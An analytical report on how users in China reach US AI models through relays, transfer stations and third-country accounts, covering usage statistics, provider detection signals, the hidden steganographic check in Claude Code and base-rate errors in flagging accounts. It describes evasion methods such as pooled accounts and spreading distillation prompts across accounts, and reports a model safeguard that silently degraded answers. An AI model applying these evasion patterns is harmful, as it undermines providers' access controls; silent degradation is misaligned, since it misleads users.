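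Many of the services that accept cryptocurrency receive it through a payment company. If that company pools many merchants' money in the same wallets, an investigator can trace a payment to the company but may not be able to tell whether the customer bought Claude tokens or something unrelated.

The 40% figure means that 40 of the 100 services accepted cryptocurrency. *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes this correctly in its text, but its headline refers to 40% of transactions. The share of transactions could be much lower. If all 100 services had equal sales and one customer in 20 paid in cryptocurrency wherever it was accepted, that share would be 2%.

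The services mainly get around the AI companies' own rules, as Feldman also says, but Chainalysis also presents them as a way around US export controls and says that the US government bars people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT. Chainalysis sells tracing software to governments, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and evasion of export controls is a stronger reason to buy it than breaches of a company's terms of service. Chainalysis's results are harder for outsiders to check than Team Cymru's because they depend on its own judgements about who owns which wallet.

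Cryptocurrency can also pay for the accounts that stations use. Some companies issue Visa- or Mastercard-branded payment cards that draw on a cryptocurrency balance. Hindustan Times' *The AI boom meets a new kind of crypto scam* (2026) raises the possibility that people in China use them to buy American AI models. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Economist, reports that some issuers didn't ask for identity documents or didn't check them properly, and that some advertised this. Other issuers limit payments to certain vendors. A purchase with one of these cards reaches the model provider as an ordinary card payment, and a survey of how stations charge their customers would miss it.

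## What usage figures for South Korea, Japan and Singapore show

If many people in China reach US models through South Korea, Japan or Singapore, usage in those countries should appear higher than their residents alone would produce. Singapore ranks near the top of the world for Claude use per person, which has led some to suspect that Chinese users account for the high ranking. But the ranking is weak evidence, because Anthropic has filtered out much of the traffic that would reveal such users, and Singapore's residents have many reasons of their own to use Claude heavily.

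No provider, government or independent researcher is known to have published an estimate of how much South Korean or Japanese traffic comes from Chinese users. The closest evidence for Japan is the Moonshot operation, whose accounts mostly appeared to be in Japan or Singapore, and there is nothing comparable for South Korea.

### What Anthropic counts

The most detailed national figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. A country with 1% of that population and 3% of the conversations scores 3.

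| Country | Index, August 2025 | Share of all conversations, August 2025 | Latest ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.57 | 0.6% | Second of 121 per head, reported September 2026 |
| South Korea | 3.73 | 3.7% | 12th of 116 per head, reported June 2026 |
| Japan | 1.86 | 3.7% | Top five in total use, November 2025 |

The rankings in the last column come from Ang's *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October* (2026), SBS Star's *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls*, and *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026).

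The top of the ranking changes often. Israel led in August 2025 and Singapore in February 2026. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia was first by July, with more than six times the expected use. Australia's score was 4.1 in Anthropic's February sample. Australians may have adopted Claude very quickly, but Anthropic also changed how it collects the data, so small changes between editions don't mean much.

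For the August 2025 figures, Anthropic located each conversation by its IP address. It dropped conversations that its geolocation supplier identified as coming from a VPN, a hosting company or an anycast address (one that servers in several places share). It also drew the sample only from the Free and Pro plans on Claude.ai. Together, these choices exclude most of the routes described so far:

| Route from China | In the August 2025 country figures? | Reason |
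|---|---|---|
| VPN server in a data centre | Only if the supplier failed to recognise it | Anthropic dropped known VPN and hosting addresses |
| Residential proxy | Probably | The address looks like an ordinary home |
| Transfer station using API keys | No | The country figures don't cover the API |
| Corporate accounts of a subsidiary | No | The sample covered only Free and Pro |

It is less clear whether the sample includes customers of transfer stations that split up subscriptions. It probably missed most of them too, because they mostly use coding tools rather than the Claude.ai chat window.

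The API is the largest gap in the figures, because software produces most of the heavy use. Anthropic's January 2026 release also has no country breakdown for the API (*Data Documentation*, 2026). A country could therefore carry a lot of Chinese API traffic without moving in the ranking, so Japan's modest score doesn't rule out such traffic there.

Revenue figures would cover the API, but they also have problems. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief on Anthropic's IPO documents, appeared about a month before Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States and that subscriptions brought in less than 20% of the total, so the country rankings describe a fairly small part of the business.

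The brief gives no figure for any Asian country. Even a complete table by country would not show how much usage comes from Chinese users, because a company normally assigns revenue to the place where the customer is registered or billed. Revenue from a Beijing firm's shell company in Singapore would count as Singaporean. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which hold the customer records for those sales.

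### Why Singapore ranks so high

Qian, who wrote ChinaTalk's study of transfer stations, says that Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026 despite having fewer people than New York City. She puts the word "surprisingly" in quotation marks and mentions the ranking straight after a sentence about how Chinese users get past the blocks, which implies that they account for some of Singapore's use. This is a reasonable argument because Singapore is a convenient exit country, Chinese users do connect through it, and extra use has a larger effect on the per-head figure when the population is small.

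But Anthropic's filter was meant to remove conversations like Qian's, which go through a VPN server in Singapore. If the geolocation supplier recognised the server as a VPN, she would not have added to Singapore's score under the August 2025 method. It is less certain whether Anthropic applied the same filter to the 2026 figures.

The score also looks less surprising beside a comparison with other rich, urban places. Appel and colleagues give US states an index relative to the US average, which was itself 3.62 on the world scale. Multiplying the two puts a state on the same scale as Singapore:

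| Place | Index relative to the US | Index relative to the world |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2.13 | 7.7 |
| New York | 1.58 | 5.7 |
| Massachusetts | 1.42 | 5.1 |
| Colorado | 1.30 | 4.7 |
| Singapore | – | 4.57 |

If Singapore were a US state, it would have ranked just below Colorado in August 2025. It looks exceptional only because it is a single city ranked against whole countries, most of which include farming regions and small towns.

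Income accounts for much of the pattern. Appel and colleagues found that countries with 1% more GDP per working-age person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person, and that income accounted for 71% of the variation between countries. They also point to office work, which suits Claude better than factory work does. In the January 2026 edition, the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the differences in use between US states.

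*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes the income explanation. It splits the countries into three income groups and finds that income explains only about 17% of the variation in usage in the middle group. This is a fair objection to the claim that income explains usage worldwide, but it matters less for Singapore, which is in the top income group and has many office jobs.

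AI use in general is also high in Singapore. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* reports that 60.9% of working-age people there used AI at the end of the year, second only to the United Arab Emirates and more than double the US figure of 28.3%. On Anthropic's index, Singapore was only about 26% ahead of the United States. If Chinese users were greatly inflating Singapore's Claude figure, I would expect its lead over the United States to be wider for Claude than for AI as a whole.

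 The comparison is rough, because Microsoft counts people and Anthropic counts conversations.

Many of the people using Claude in Singapore work at regional headquarters. OpenAI has had its Asian headquarters there since late 2024, and the AI companies Cognition and Sierra have also chosen the city for regional offices. Ang reports that Plaud, which makes AI note-taking devices, expanded its Singapore team from 10 people to about 100 in nine months. Some companies also route internet traffic from offices in neighbouring countries through a central gateway, so an employee in Jakarta might appear to be in Singapore for reasons unrelated to China.

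### What the Seychelles outlier suggests

The Seychelles' figures do look like the result of relay traffic. In August 2025, the country was in the second-lowest of the four main usage groups, with an index between 0.37 and 0.85. In the November data, its index was many times larger than that of any comparable country. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* calls it a glaring outlier, "plausibly dominated by VPN / proxy traffic".

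That explanation is convincing, because neither incomes nor office jobs change that much in three months. Offshore hosting firms often register in the Seychelles, so a geolocation database may also place addresses there when they are used elsewhere. The figures don't show where the users were, and they could have been in Russia or Iran as easily as in China.

The case suggests that relay traffic can get past Anthropic's filter and is easiest to notice in a very small country. If the August 2025 sample had included 1,000 routed conversations each for Singapore and South Korea, they would have made up 19% of Singapore's roughly 5,400 conversations but less than 3% of South Korea's 35,300. Removing them would have cut Singapore's index from 4.57 to about 3.7. Because routed use is harder to detect in a country with a large population, a country's rank per head is a poor guide to how much routed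 use passes through it.

### South Korea is harder to explain than Singapore

South Korea and Japan have similar incomes per head, yet South Korea's index in August 2025 was twice Japan's, so income can't explain the gap. Routed use could in principle explain it, but only if half of the conversations counted for South Korea came from abroad, even after Anthropic had removed the VPN and hosting addresses it knew about.

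Strong demand among Koreans is a simpler explanation, and that demand extends to ChatGPT. OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. A blog post, *Korea Uses Claude 3.5x Its Expected Share* (2026), puts monthly users in South Korea in April 2026 at 2.41 million for Claude and 23.45 million for ChatGPT, which would be nearly half the population.

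Monthly user counts for South Korea usually come from firms that track a panel of local phones. If these counts did too, they would leave out a programmer in Shanghai with a Seoul IP address, and so would be good evidence of domestic demand. But a blog is a weak source for such numbers, and user counts don't show how much each person uses the model.

Anthropic says that Korean use of Claude is concentrated in technical and creative work, and that its meetups have drawn hundreds of Korean developers since September 2025. Neither point distinguishes Koreans from Chinese users, because programmers are also the main users of Claude in China and the meetup attendees are a tiny part of a market of millions.

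Anthropic's spending may be better evidence of where its customers are. The company can see their bills and contracts, and it has opened offices in Tokyo and Seoul and announced one in Singapore. It would be odd to hire sales staff in Seoul if it thought most of its Korean customers were actually in China, but it could still open an office there if it thought a tenth of them were.

South Korea's rank for usage per head also fell, from the top five in Anthropic (2025) to 12th in the ranking reported in June 2026. Its score fell only from 3.73 to about 3.5, so it dropped mostly because other countries overtook it. If many more Chinese users had started reaching Claude.ai through Korean addresses that passed the filter, the score should have risen.

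### How a Chinese holiday could separate the two

Any usage figure for Japan is a sum:

observed use = domestic use + routed use

Japan's total doesn't separate local use from use routed from China, but a provider could estimate the routed share by comparing usage during Chinese and Japanese holidays, which fall at different times.

Suppose that a provider receives 1,000 requests a day from Japanese addresses, 925 from people in Japan and 75 from people in China. During Spring Festival, China's new year holiday, routed use falls by 40%, or 30 requests. Domestic use stays the same, so the total drops to 970, a dip of 3%. If *h* is the fraction by which routed use falls, the provider can work backwards from the dip:

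routed share = observed dip ÷ *h* = 3% ÷ 40% = 7.5%

These numbers are illustrative and are not an estimate for Japan.

Spring Festival is a useful test for Japan because the Japanese celebrate New Year on 1 January and work through the lunar new year. China's official break in 2026 ran from 15 to 23 February, and Japan's only public holiday in that period was the Emperor's Birthday on 23 February. South Korea also celebrates the lunar new year and had public holidays from 16 to 18 February, so a dip in South Korean traffic that week would mostly reflect Koreans visiting their families. Singapore has the same problem because it had two days off and its population is mostly ethnic Chinese.

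For South Korea, China's National Day break in early October can be a better test. In 2026 it ran from 1 to 7 October, when South Korea had only one weekday off. But in 2025 it overlapped with Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival, so the test would not have worked.

China also makes people work some weekend days to make up for its long holidays. Saturday 28 February 2026 was one of these working days, but an ordinary Saturday in Japan and South Korea. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal conversations rise from about 35% of chat use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If 7.5% of a country's conversations came from people who were at work that Saturday, the personal share would be only about one percentage point lower than on a normal Saturday, but this difference wouldn't depend on anyone's holiday plans.

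### What could go wrong with the holiday test

The result depends heavily on *h*, which nobody has published. Office workers may stop using Claude during the nine-day holiday, while hobbyists may use it more because they have time for their own projects. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users do less work on things like data storage at weekends and more on games, AI agents and automated trading. A provider could estimate *h* from accounts it already knows to be Chinese, although those may not behave like the accounts it hasn't found. Outsiders could compare traffic between China and known relays before and during the holiday.

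Domestic use may also change during the same week. The table below shows the routed share that a 3% dip would imply under different assumptions.

| Fall in routed use (*h*) | Domestic use falls 1% | Domestic use unchanged | Domestic use rises 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.9% |

The same dip could mean that either 2.5% or 19% of the traffic is routed. Growth also makes the dip harder to measure. According to the blog post on South Korea, the number of Claude users there grew twelvefold in a year, or about 5% a week if growth was steady. That would completely hide a 3% dip, so the provider would have to compare usage during the holiday with the trend before and after it, preferably over several years.

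A distillation campaign that sends automated requests around the clock would produce no dip at the new year, so the test would count all of its traffic as domestic. Because the test can only find routed use that follows people's habits, it would tend to underestimate the total.

Chance is a smaller problem. In a sample of a million conversations, about 35,000 would come from Japan, and that count would typically differ by around 0.75% between two such samples, so a 3% dip would stand out. Singapore would have only about 5,400 conversations and a typical difference of nearly 2%, so a dip of that size could easily be chance. A provider that used its complete records wouldn't have this problem in either country.

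Anthropic already has suitable data because it now samples conversations continuously. Its June 2026 report shows that US tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, then dropped sharply on 16 April. However, Anthropic releases the more detailed data only as monthly totals. A nine-day dip of 3% would lower February's total by about 1%, which outsiders would struggle to tell apart from ordinary changes.

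### Language, hours and crackdowns

The most obvious further test is the language of the conversations. A large amount of simplified Chinese from Japanese addresses would be suspicious, but more than 800,000 Chinese citizens live in Japan, and many of them would write to Claude in Chinese. Programmers in China may also write prompts in English, and their code looks much like code from anywhere else. The test is close to useless in Singapore, where many residents read and write simplified Chinese.

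Conversation language is better evidence when combined with the timing of Spring Festival. If Chinese-language conversations from Japanese addresses fell sharply during the holiday while Japanese-language ones held steady, a general slump in Japan couldn't be the cause. Chinese residents of Japan who take the week off would still distort the result, though probably less than they distort a simple count of conversations by language.

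Request times are less useful for detecting users in China. China is one hour behind Japan and South Korea, and people's use of Claude closely follows the time of day, with recipe requests peaking at around 6 p.m. But if 7.5% of users lived one hour behind the rest, the average request time would shift by only 4.5 minutes. Differences in working hours or dinner times between two countries could easily be larger than that. Singapore is in the same time zone as China, so this method doesn't work there.

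Unusual patterns of work can also reveal relays. Appel and colleagues found that a notable part of Utah's Claude use appeared to be linked to coordinated abuse, and that users there gave Claude whole tasks with little discussion far more often than average. Checking for such patterns might reveal a large automated operation behind Korean addresses, but would miss a programmer in Hangzhou who uses Claude in the same way as a programmer in Seoul.

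Finally, a provider could measure how a country's traffic changes after a crackdown on Chinese accounts. If use dropped in Japan right after a wave of bans but not in comparable countries, the size of the drop would suggest a minimum for routed use. This estimate would be rough, because banned users can return with new accounts within days or switch to another exit country, and some banned accounts may belong to people who really live in Japan. The method also requires a crackdown that affects the traffic being counted. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 came between two editions of its index, but the rule was aimed at companies and the index covered personal plans, so comparing the two editions wouldn't show whether the rule worked.

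## How providers detect routed access in their own data

Country totals mix routed users with everyone else, but a provider can examine individual accounts. It has the IP address of each request, the payment details and the text of the conversation. It has to infer where the user is and who owns the user's employer, because none of this data shows either directly. Some of the accounts it flags will therefore belong to legitimate customers in Seoul or Tokyo.

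### What each signal can establish

The signals come from four layers: the connection, the account, the device and the user's behaviour.

| Layer | Signals | What they can establish | Public evidence that a provider uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Address, type of network, match with a known relay | The request came through a data centre or a relay | Anthropic compares IP addresses and looks for shared infrastructure |
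| Account | Payment method, phone number, age, links to other accounts | Several accounts have the same owner or supplier | Anthropic names shared payment methods, and OpenAI blocks payment methods from unsupported countries |
| Device | Time zone, language | Somebody set the computer up for use in China | Claude Code checked some users' time zones until July 2026 |
| Behaviour | Simultaneous use, volume, timing, repeated prompts | Many people, or a program, are using the account | Anthropic names coordinated timing and repeated prompts |

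Providers can check the connection more easily than any other layer, but it is also the easiest to misread. Team Cymru gave providers the addresses of the relays it found by scanning, and a request from one of those addresses almost certainly came through a relay. But the match doesn't show which country the relay's customer is in, and a relay that uses residential proxies won't match.

Links between accounts are more informative than the details of any single account. A Japanese card on one account proves little, but 200 accounts that share a card and opened in the same week probably have one owner, though that owner could be a Japanese company buying subscriptions for its staff. Anthropic concluded from such links that DeepSeek was "load balancing", or dividing work among its accounts to get more done and avoid detection.

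A time zone is better evidence of a user's location, since most laptops set theirs according to where they are. But a Chinese student in Osaka may leave a laptop on Shanghai time, and an API request from a company's server usually doesn't include a time zone.

An account's behaviour can suggest that it is being used for distillation, but it doesn't show where the user is. Anthropic has built several classifiers and what it calls behavioural fingerprinting systems to find distillation in its API traffic. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to score new ones, in this case by how closely an account's requests resemble distillation. One of Anthropic's classifiers detects prompts designed to make Claude write out its reasoning. A behavioural fingerprint summarises an account's habits, such as the timing and wording of its requests, and can link a new account to one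 the provider has already banned. These systems would flag a lab in California that was copying Claude, but would probably miss a programmer in Hangzhou who uses Claude for ordinary work.

Providers are vague about the rest, presumably on purpose. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED only that the company uses a range of evolving detection systems, including identity verification, according to the article that the University of Georgia reposted. Outsiders infer that phone numbers, account age, device language and simultaneous use also matter, because providers can see these things and because users report losing accounts even though they had a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign card.

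Some of the inferences are shaky. A Chinese blogger, in 虎嗅网's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), reports that users found an IP address tracker in the emails notifying them of their bans. Such trackers are common in company email and can record the IP address of whoever opens a message. But a tracker in an email about a ban can't have caused that ban. At most, it could help Anthropic recognise the same person's next account, and the blogger doesn't show that Anthropic used it that way.

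### How the signals combine

Suppose an account pays with a Korean card and always connects from a data centre in Seoul. This could be an employee working through a company gateway. If some requests come from computers on Shanghai time, the company may have Chinese staff or people travelling. But if the account is also four days old, keeps 15 conversations going at all hours and shares its card with 200 other accounts, a transfer station is by far the simplest explanation.

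Signals add up like this only when they have different innocent explanations. A Chinese time zone, a Chinese-language browser and prompts in Chinese can all appear because the user is Chinese, which isn't against any of the providers' rules. A provider that counted them as three separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident that a Chinese engineer living in Tokyo was using routed access.

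OpenAI probably also relied on a combination of evidence when it accused DeepSeek. In its February memo to the US House committee, OpenAI reported that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide their source, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security quotes the memo as saying the employees wrote code to obtain outputs "in programmatic ways". If the routers hid where the requests came from, OpenAI must have linked the accounts to DeepSeek through something other than the requests' addresses.

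### Why shared accounts are so hard to read

All of this assumes that an account belongs to one person or company, but a transfer station puts many customers on each account and may also spread each customer over many accounts.

Users' location is the first information a provider loses when access is routed through a third country. Say a station in Tokyo has 40 customers on one account, 35 in mainland China and five students in Seoul who want cheap tokens. The provider sees a Tokyo address for all of them, and it can't correctly classify the account as Chinese or not because the account has users both inside and outside China. The number of routed accounts can also be very different from the number of people using them, so a provider that published either figure would need to specify which it had counted.

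It is also harder to tell who is using an account when labs' requests are mixed with those of ordinary customers, as they were in the network of more than 20,000 accounts. If a lab spreads 100,000 variations of one prompt evenly across 20,000 accounts, each account carries five of them. If each account also carries 100 requests from other people, the lab's prompts make up less than 5% of its traffic, and five similar questions from one account are not unusual.

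A provider can see the pattern only by comparing accounts, which is why Anthropic built separate tools to find coordinated activity. This comparison reveals the network but doesn't distinguish between its customers. Someone who bought cheap access for homework help uses the same accounts as the lab, so a ban cuts off both.

### Comparing notes with rivals

A relay that serves several labs probably buys access from several providers, so each provider sees part of its traffic. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities. These might include a relay's address or the details of a card used on many accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum,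 an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

Comparing data between providers should help most with mixed accounts. A relay may look like one busy company to OpenAI and another to Anthropic, until the two providers find that both "companies" use the same servers and send the same prompts.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists the address of an office in Busan as a relay and two others copy the entry, three companies will appear to agree when only one investigated. The firms would need to record which of them had found each entry independently. The public reports don't describe how they handle this, or how someone could get off a shared list.

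### The hidden check in Claude Code

The best-documented detection method is unannounced code inside Claude Code that checked for signs of a Chinese user and secretly passed the result to Anthropic. At the end of June 2026, a web developer who goes by Thereallo and a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 each published an analysis of the code. News reports differ on which of them was first.

Claude Code normally sends requests directly to Anthropic. Customers of transfer stations point it at a different server, as do companies that run an internal gateway for their staff's AI use. When configured this way, Claude Code checked whether the computer was set to a mainland Chinese time zone, whether the server's name was on a built-in list, and whether that name included the name of a Chinese AI lab.

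The tool then recorded the answers by slightly changing the punctuation in a line giving today's date, which it adds to the instructions it sends with a user's request. A person reading the line would be unlikely to notice the changes, but software receiving the request could detect them. Hiding information in something that looks ordinary is called steganography. The mark held only the three yes-or-no answers, which have eight possible combinations. It didn't include the server's name or anything from the user's files.

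A transfer station replaces the customer's address and account with its own, but it has to pass on the text of the prompt for the model to do the job. A mark in the text therefore reaches Anthropic even though almost everything else that identifies the customer is gone. This is probably why Anthropic hid the mark there, though it hasn't said so.

The check mainly detected relays. It did nothing when Claude Code sent requests directly to Anthropic, so a programmer in Shanghai who used a VPN and a personal account would not have triggered it. It was much narrower than headlines about a tracker for Chinese users suggest.

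### How good the evidence is

There is little doubt that the check exists. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) published the relevant code from a copy of the program that carried Anthropic's digital signature, so nobody else could have added it. The finding comes from reading the code, not from observing a marked request, because Thereallo's own computer didn't meet the conditions for a mark. 机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026) describes a GitHub report that repeated this reading and found the same mechanism in three recent versions.

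According to LegitMichel777, cited in The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the check first appeared in a version Anthropic released on 2 April, and the release notes didn't mention it. Anthropic had also scrambled the list of servers so that a simple text search wouldn't find it.

虎嗅网's blogger counted 147 entries in the list. According to Thereallo, they include resellers, Chinese AI companies and the corporate domains of Baidu, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. Anthropic evidently thought it possible that staff at these companies were reaching Claude through their employers' own gateways, which is close to what the Financial Times reported about Ant in July. The list doesn't prove that they were, but it does show that Anthropic was checking for ownership as well as location, because an employee of a Chinese company who worked through its gateway from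 Singapore would also have matched the list.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the check on X. He called it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one for a while, and promised that it would be gone from the next day's release. 屠 (2026) points out in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* that Anthropic neither disputed the technical details nor explained why it had not disclosed the check.

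Much less is known about what happened to the marks after they arrived. Penligent, a security company, notes that Anthropic had not published a technical description of how its servers processed them or how long it kept the data. Many Chinese users lost their accounts in the same days, and 虎嗅网's blogger lost one of two paid accounts. It is unclear whether the marks led to these bans, because the check had been running for almost three months by then and Shihipar's "stronger mitigations" could equally have caused them.

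The mark might also help explain how Anthropic detected DeepSeek's alleged forwarding of customers' requests to Claude in July. When a programmer used an older copy of Claude Code with DeepSeek's model, the tool would have marked the prompts as going to a Chinese lab. If DeepSeek forwarded those prompts unchanged, they would have reached Anthropic with the mark still in them. This is a guess, and Anthropic may well have found the forwarding another way.

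### Was the secrecy justified?

Critics objected to Anthropic hiding its check for resellers inside a program that can read a user's files and run commands on the user's computer. Few objected to the check itself. Thereallo thought looking for resellers made sense, and called the feature a "weird choice" rather than a malicious one. But developers accept that level of access because they trust the company, and Thereallo argued that a hidden signal makes all its other privacy promises harder to believe. Anthropic could have sent the same information openly and described it in the release notes.

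LegitMichel777 called the check "a fundamental violation of user trust". Belanger (2026) reports in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that privacy advocates saw it as evidence that Anthropic was willing to go too far to monitor its users. The criticism was awkward for Anthropic because it had fought the US government over the use of Claude to surveil Americans. A blogger on 虎嗅网 goes further and argues that the check broke the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but this is one user's reading of the law, not a regulator's finding.

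Anthropic had a reason to keep the check secret, since a check that everyone knows about is easier to defeat, and banks don't publish their fraud rules either. But this check was on the customers' own computers, where anyone patient enough could find it, and somebody did within three months. Both researchers also thought that a capable opponent could have got past it easily. If so, it would have worked best against careless resellers and, as Thereallo put it, "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Anthropic hasn't published how many resellers the check caught, so outsiders can't weigh its benefit against the loss of trust. My guess is that an announced check would have caught nearly as many of the careless ones.

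Alibaba reacted quickly. An internal notice on 2 July listed Claude Code as high-risk software and banned it from 10 July, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026). (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.) Employees were to use Alibaba's own coding tool, Qoder, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Security may not have been the only motive, since a source told Reuters that the company could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms.

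On 8 July, a vulnerability platform run by China's industry ministry warned that the tool's "built-in monitoring mechanism" could send sensitive information to a remote server without consent, and called this a backdoor. A backdoor is normally a hidden way into a system, but the code the researchers described only sent out a mark.

*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code. The ministry's platform seems to have accepted that people there were using it. Although the product isn't available in China, the platform advised developers to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one.

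Bork reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that Cai Peng, a partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, expected more Chinese companies to follow Alibaba. If they do, the controversy may reduce Claude use inside large Chinese companies more than the hidden check did.

### Why an accurate test can be mostly wrong

Any detection system must allow for the fact that most accounts in a supported country are probably genuine. Suppose a provider has a million accounts in one country and a test that catches 90% of the routed ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. If most of the accounts are genuine, the test will still flag more than 5,000 of them by mistake.

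| | 3% of accounts routed | 0.3% of accounts routed |
|---|---|---|
| Routed accounts | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Routed accounts flagged | 27,000 | 2,700 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 9,700 | 9,970 |
| Total flagged | 36,700 | 12,670 |
| Share of flags that are right | 74% | 21% |

The test is the same in both columns. What changes is the number of routed accounts there are to find, while the number of genuine customers it flags hardly moves. With 3% routed, about one flag in four is a mistake. With 0.3%, nearly four in five are. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and the general formula is:

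share of flags that are right = *cp* ÷ (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of accounts that are routed, *c* is the share of routed accounts that the test catches, and *f* is the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags. Nobody outside the providers knows these values for South Korea or Japan, so the table shows how this kind of test behaves in general, not how Anthropic's test performs.

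A provider could make its test stricter to reduce wrong flags, but a stricter test usually catches fewer routed accounts. If 0.3% of a million accounts are routed and the test still catches 90% of them, it could wrongly flag only about 300 of the 997,000 genuine accounts, or one in 3,300, for nine flags in ten to be right. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they have to balance prevention against easy access to their products. Customers who are wrongly flagged may move to a competitor.

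A second test helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first's. Suppose the provider applies another test of the same quality to the 12,670 flagged accounts in the right-hand column. With unrelated errors, it correctly flags 2,430 routed accounts and wrongly flags only about 100 genuine ones, so 96% of the remaining flags are right. But if both tests rely partly on the same signal, such as a user writing in Chinese, the second might repeat half of the first's mistakes. Then 4,985 genuine accounts would remain flagged, and only 33% of the flags would be right.

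### What the flags could reveal about the total

The same arithmetic could give a provider an estimate of how much routed access there is, which is more than outsiders can get from country rankings. It would start with the share of all accounts that the test flags, subtract the share it would flag by mistake, and correct for the routed accounts it misses:

routed share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

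In the right-hand column, the test flags 1.267% of accounts, and the formula correctly gives 0.3% as the share that are routed. But the provider has to know *f*, the share of genuine accounts wrongly flagged, almost exactly. For the same number of flags, the formula gives 0.63% if the provider puts *f* at 0.7%, but only 0.08%, about an eighth as much, if it puts *f* at 1.2%.

To measure *f*, the provider needs a large sample of accounts it knows to be genuine, such as those whose owners have proved who and where they are. People who agree to do that may not be typical. Measuring *c* is even harder, because the routed accounts a provider knows about are mostly ones it has already caught. A test that catches 90% of those could do much worse on the rest. The provider could buy access from transfer stations and see how many of the accounts behind them its test flags, but this would miss private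 arrangements such as a company's own gateway.

### Genuine users in South Korea and Japan

If South Korea has about 2.41 million monthly Claude users, as the blog post reported, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would affect about 24,000 people. The 1% is a hypothetical rate, but even a tenth of it would affect about 2,400.

Some genuine users would be wrongly flagged more often than others. Suppose Chinese residents make up 1% of the genuine users in Japan, and a test wrongly flags 20% of them but only 0.8% of everyone else. The test still wrongly flags about 1% of genuine users overall, so it looks as good as before, but a Chinese resident is 25 times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly flagged. Other people with unusual but legitimate records would also be at higher risk, such as a Korean engineer who works through a company gateway, or a family in Osaka whose television box is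 secretly part of a proxy network.

Location errors have already caused requests from some customers in South Korea to be refused, including those from programs in Google's Seoul data centre and from the Gemini user whose traffic went through Hong Kong. These cases did not involve account bans, but they show that an honest customer can fail a check through no fault of their own and may need outside help to find out why.

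A provider is likely to underestimate how many users it wrongly flags, because it learns about these errors mainly when someone complains. A user who switches to another model instead looks the same in the records as a reseller who has moved on to the next account. If the provider uses those records to build its next classifier, it trains the classifier to repeat the mistake.

South Korean reporting on the Claude Code affair focused more on dependence on foreign companies than on wrongful bans. 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] "몰래 추적하고 성능까지 바꿨다"…통제 불가능한 해외 AI 리스크*, treats the hidden check as one of several reasons for the country to control its own AI. Another reason was a safeguard in Fable 5, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's safety document. When the safeguard detected frontier model development, it lowered the quality of the answers without telling the user. Some users complained that the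 answers they got for ordinary programming work had also got worse.

Those complaints don't prove that the safeguard misfired, since people also blame hidden causes when a model fails at something difficult. The safeguard was also based on the type of work, not the user's location. But a provider could respond to suspected routed access in the same silent way. A genuine customer in Seoul who was wrongly flagged might then notice that the model seemed worse, but would have no ban to appeal.

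## What account bans and identity checks have achieved

A provider that suspects routed access can refuse the connection, close the account, ask who owns the customer's company, or ask for proof of identity. Anthropic does all four. Many people in China have lost their accounts as a result, but the published figures measure how much enforcement there has been, not how many people have stopped using Claude.

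| Measure | Cost to the provider | Cost to a genuine user | Cost to a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an address | Very little | An error, if a server in the wrong place handles the request | Another server or proxy |
| Closing an account | Revenue, refunds and staff time for appeals | Interrupted work, and perhaps the account | The rest of the subscription, and a new account |
| Checking ownership | Some large customers, and staff to read company records | Paperwork, for firms with complicated ownership | Little, unless it buys through a company |
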